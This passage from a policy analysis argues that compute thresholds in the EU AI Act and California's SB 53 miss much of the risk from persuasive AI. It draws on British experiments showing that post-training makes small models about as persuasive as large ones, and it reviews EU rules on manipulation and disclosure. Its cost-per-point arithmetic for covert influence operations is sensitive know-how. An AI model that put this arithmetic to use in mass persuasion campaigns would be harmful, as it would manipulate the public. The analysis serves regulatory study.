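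4. Compute thresholds therefore miss much of the risk from persuasive AI.

EU legislators accepted something close to the first premise. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls 10^25 an initial threshold and says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk.

By that standard, compute performs rather poorly for persuasion. The four commercial models in the third British experiment scatter around the pooled slope of 1.59 points with a standard deviation of roughly 1.9 points. If other models scatter as much, the probability that a model with ten times the compute of another is also more persuasive is

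Φ(1.59 / (1.9 × √2)) ≈ 0.72,

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. Guessing would be right half the time. For a hundredfold difference in compute, the probability rises to about 0.88, so compute still separates very small models from very large ones fairly well. Four models give only a crude estimate of the scatter.

The third premise rests mainly on the experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with help from a reward model, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table compares the models in the later British experiments with the two legal compute thresholds. The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third.

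| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 × 10^23 | No | No | 5.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with selected replies | 7.5 × 10^23 | No | No | 8.97 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | 7.64 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | about 3.8 × 10^25 | Probably | No | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | about 3.8 × 10^25 | Probably | No | 11.76 |
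| GPT-4.5 | about 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably | 10.51 |
| Grok-3-beta | about 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably | 9.05 |

Training Llama-3.1-8B took about a thirteenth of the compute set by the EU threshold, yet with selected replies it was about as persuasive as Grok-3, which took an estimated 620 times as much compute as Llama-3.1-8B. The most persuasive model in the table, the newer GPT-4o, is probably below the US threshold. The compute figures for commercial models are estimates, and if the one for GPT-4o is four times too high, that model is below the EU threshold too.

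However, the small model relied on a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The system therefore depended on a model that is probably above the EU compute threshold, and on a company that could have refused to help.

### Why moving the line would not help

Regulators would have to lower the threshold a long way to cover more persuasive models, because a model with better post-training can match an ordinary one that took far more compute to train. At the pooled slope, the 3.50-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is equivalent to using 10^(3.50 / 1.59) ≈ 160 times the compute. To include every model that could match an ordinary model at the EU line, regulators would have to lower the line to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Qwen1.5-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters. This calculation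 assumes that OpenAI's post-training would help a small model as much as it helped GPT-4o. That may overstate the gain, but even half the gain would require a line about 13 times lower than the current one.

Political pressure is in the opposite direction, toward a higher threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of an EU code of practice expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the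 presumption of systemic risk. The Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

These critics object that the threshold covers too many models, while the argument from persuasion is that it covers too few. Both can be right because they concern different risks. A threshold of 10^26 might suit risks that appear only in the most advanced models, but it would probably exempt both versions of GPT-4o.

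### Replies in defence of thresholds

A threshold can be a useful first filter even if it predicts persuasiveness badly. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and the instructions for that review show that legislators want a threshold that lets developers know before training whether the law will apply to them, is simple to assess, and can be verified by outsiders. Compute meets the first two conditions well because developers plan their training runs in advance. Developers can measure persuasive effect only after training, and only by recruiting thousands of people.

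The same compute threshold also has to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so its weakness for persuasion is not a good reason to abandon it. In the EU, a company whose model passes the threshold must assess the model's systemic risks, so a crude threshold is acceptable if that assessment is careful.

The difficulty is with models that are never assessed. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes made to address the bill's opponents. The threshold therefore reflects a compromise about which developers to burden as well as a judgment about risk.

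A second defence of compute thresholds is that the largest developers reach the most people. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could influence far more people than someone running a small model on a laptop, even if both models are equally persuasive. This is a strong argument, but it supports using compute only as a stand-in for the number of users, which a law could count directly if reach is the main concern.

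The best post-training may also stay with the largest developers. OpenAI's methods produced the most persuasive model in the British experiments, and outsiders cannot copy them because they are not public. A compute threshold may therefore cover the right companies, but only because the developers that use the most compute also have the best post-training. For the threshold to help, these companies would have to repeat their persuasion tests after major post-training updates, because a regulator who checked only estimated training compute could not tell the two versions of GPT-4o apart.

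### Concentration and spread of persuasive power

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their conversation experiments around two nearly opposite worries. If persuasion rose steeply with scale, the few organisations with access to the largest models would gain a large advantage, further concentrating power. But if small open models could become highly persuasive, many more people could misuse them, including operators of fake accounts and governments trying to cause unrest abroad.

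At the pooled slope of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, a company with 1,000 times the compute of a smaller rival has an expected advantage of 4.8 points. If the slope were 5 points, the advantage would be 15. If both sides used a reward model to select replies, the 4.8-point advantage would shrink to about 3.1, because selection helped open models more than commercial ones.

If persuasiveness rises only slowly with compute, that weakens the case that compute alone will concentrate persuasive power, but exclusive post-training methods could still concentrate it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that small persuasive systems could also spread without the safeguards of commercial models.

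People could cause harm with small models without matching the leading companies. The small Llama model with selected replies moved opinion by about 9 points, while the championship debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* moved it by 8.3. The experiments differed too much for a direct comparison, but a model well behind the leading ones may be roughly as persuasive as a skilled human, and it can hold many conversations at once.

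Whether widespread access to persuasive models is worse than concentrated access depends partly on who else has the same tools. In an election, two campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots might largely cancel each other out, whereas a single company with a large lead would face no such opposition. But the effects cancel only if the same voters hear both sides, and the target of a scam has no opposing campaign to warn them.

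### Persuasive effect, reach and cost

The total change in opinion is the average effect on everyone contacted multiplied by the number of people contacted. Suppose someone uses a small model to contact 1 million people. If 1% of them talk with it and the effect on them is 9 points, the total is 90,000 points. If a company slightly slants the political answers of a chatbot with 100 million users and moves the average user by 0.1 points, the total is 10 million, about 110 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small effect can change total opinion more than a large one if it reaches enough people.

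Costs matter as well, because an operation with a fixed budget has to choose between a better model and a larger audience. Its cost for each point of opinion change is

(cost of reaching one person / share who talk + cost of one conversation) / persuasive effect.

If reaching a person costs 5 cents, 1% of the people reached talk, and a conversation itself costs 10 cents, the total cost per conversation is $5.10. If each conversation has an effect of 9 points, the cost is about 57 cents per point. Using a model trained with ten times the compute would lower this to 48 cents, even if its conversations cost no more. Doubling the share of people who talk would lower it to 29 cents, so an operation like this would benefit more from finding willing listeners than from using a larger model.

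The limited evidence from real campaigns points the same way. In the campaign that Tadepalli described, only 1.7% of voters responded to messages from a chatbot. Covert influence operations are harder to evaluate than ordinary campaigns like this one, because investigators who uncover fake accounts can count their posts and followers but rarely have a control group to show whether anyone's opinion changed. A low response rate is also less of an obstacle for an operation that runs popular accounts or joins existing discussions.

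Persuasiveness still matters, because once a company or campaign has people's attention, a more persuasive model changes more minds at little extra cost. Better models therefore add the most risk where an audience already exists, which strengthens the case for rules based on reach.

### Testing models before release

Regulators could require developers to measure persuasion directly. A test with human participants would detect a gain from post-training even if the post-training added almost no compute. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for starting opinions, comparing two models with a margin of error of 1 point takes about 3,100 people per model. Paying 6,200 people £12 an hour for 15 minutes costs about £18,600 before fees, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

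Deciding what score on a persuasion test is unacceptable would be difficult. The same model might exceed a 12-point limit when tested with its best prompt but stay under it with a vague one. A high score also does not show whether a model misleads people or explains a good case well. Google DeepMind has not published a figure for its own alert threshold. Testing before release also would not stop someone from downloading an open model and privately training it to persuade.

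### The EU code of practice

The most specific rules on persuasion are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act's systemic-risk rules. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

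CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that manipulation is one of four risks that signatories to the code must always assess. The code also treats the number of users as a source of risk, so an assessment can consider reach as well as persuasive effect. Its testing standards include large enough samples and prompts of varying strength, which would address some of the problems that distort existing comparisons between models. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

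The code applies only to models with systemic risk, so in practice it also depends on the compute threshold. The Commission could designate a smaller model, but this power suits models that match the leading ones in general capability or impact. A small model trained only to persuade would probably not qualify, and regulators might not know it exists.

Weak scaling also creates a legal difficulty under the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. If small models can manipulate people almost as effectively as large ones, a company might argue that manipulation does not meet this definition. The experts who led the drafting have urged the Commission to enforce the rules only for risks specific to the most advanced models. A strict reading of that policy could weaken the manipulation provisions they helped write.

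### Rules on use, disclosure and platforms

Rules on use can cover small models because they do not depend on training compute. The AI Act has banned certain manipulative and deceptive techniques since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The ban may not cover the most effective methods, however. Facts and evidence persuaded people most in the British experiments, so a campaign could be very persuasive without techniques that regulators most readily recognise as manipulative. Authorities must also find the people responsible, which is difficult when they operate anonymously from abroad.

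Disclosure lets people judge the source. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and to disclose deepfakes. Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate. These rules apply regardless of model size, but operators of covert campaigns are the least likely to obey them. The scaling experiments did not compare people who knew they were talking to an AI with people who did not, so they do not measure how much disclosure would reduce persuasion.

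Duties on platforms come closest to regulating reach. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, as Mondaq reports. It can carry out inspections and impose recurring penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. This could cover a chatbot inside a major social network, regardless of the chatbot's training compute, but not directly a small model that an outsider uses to run fake accounts there. Platforms would have to detect those accounts by their behaviour, and would miss conversations by email or on the operator's own website.
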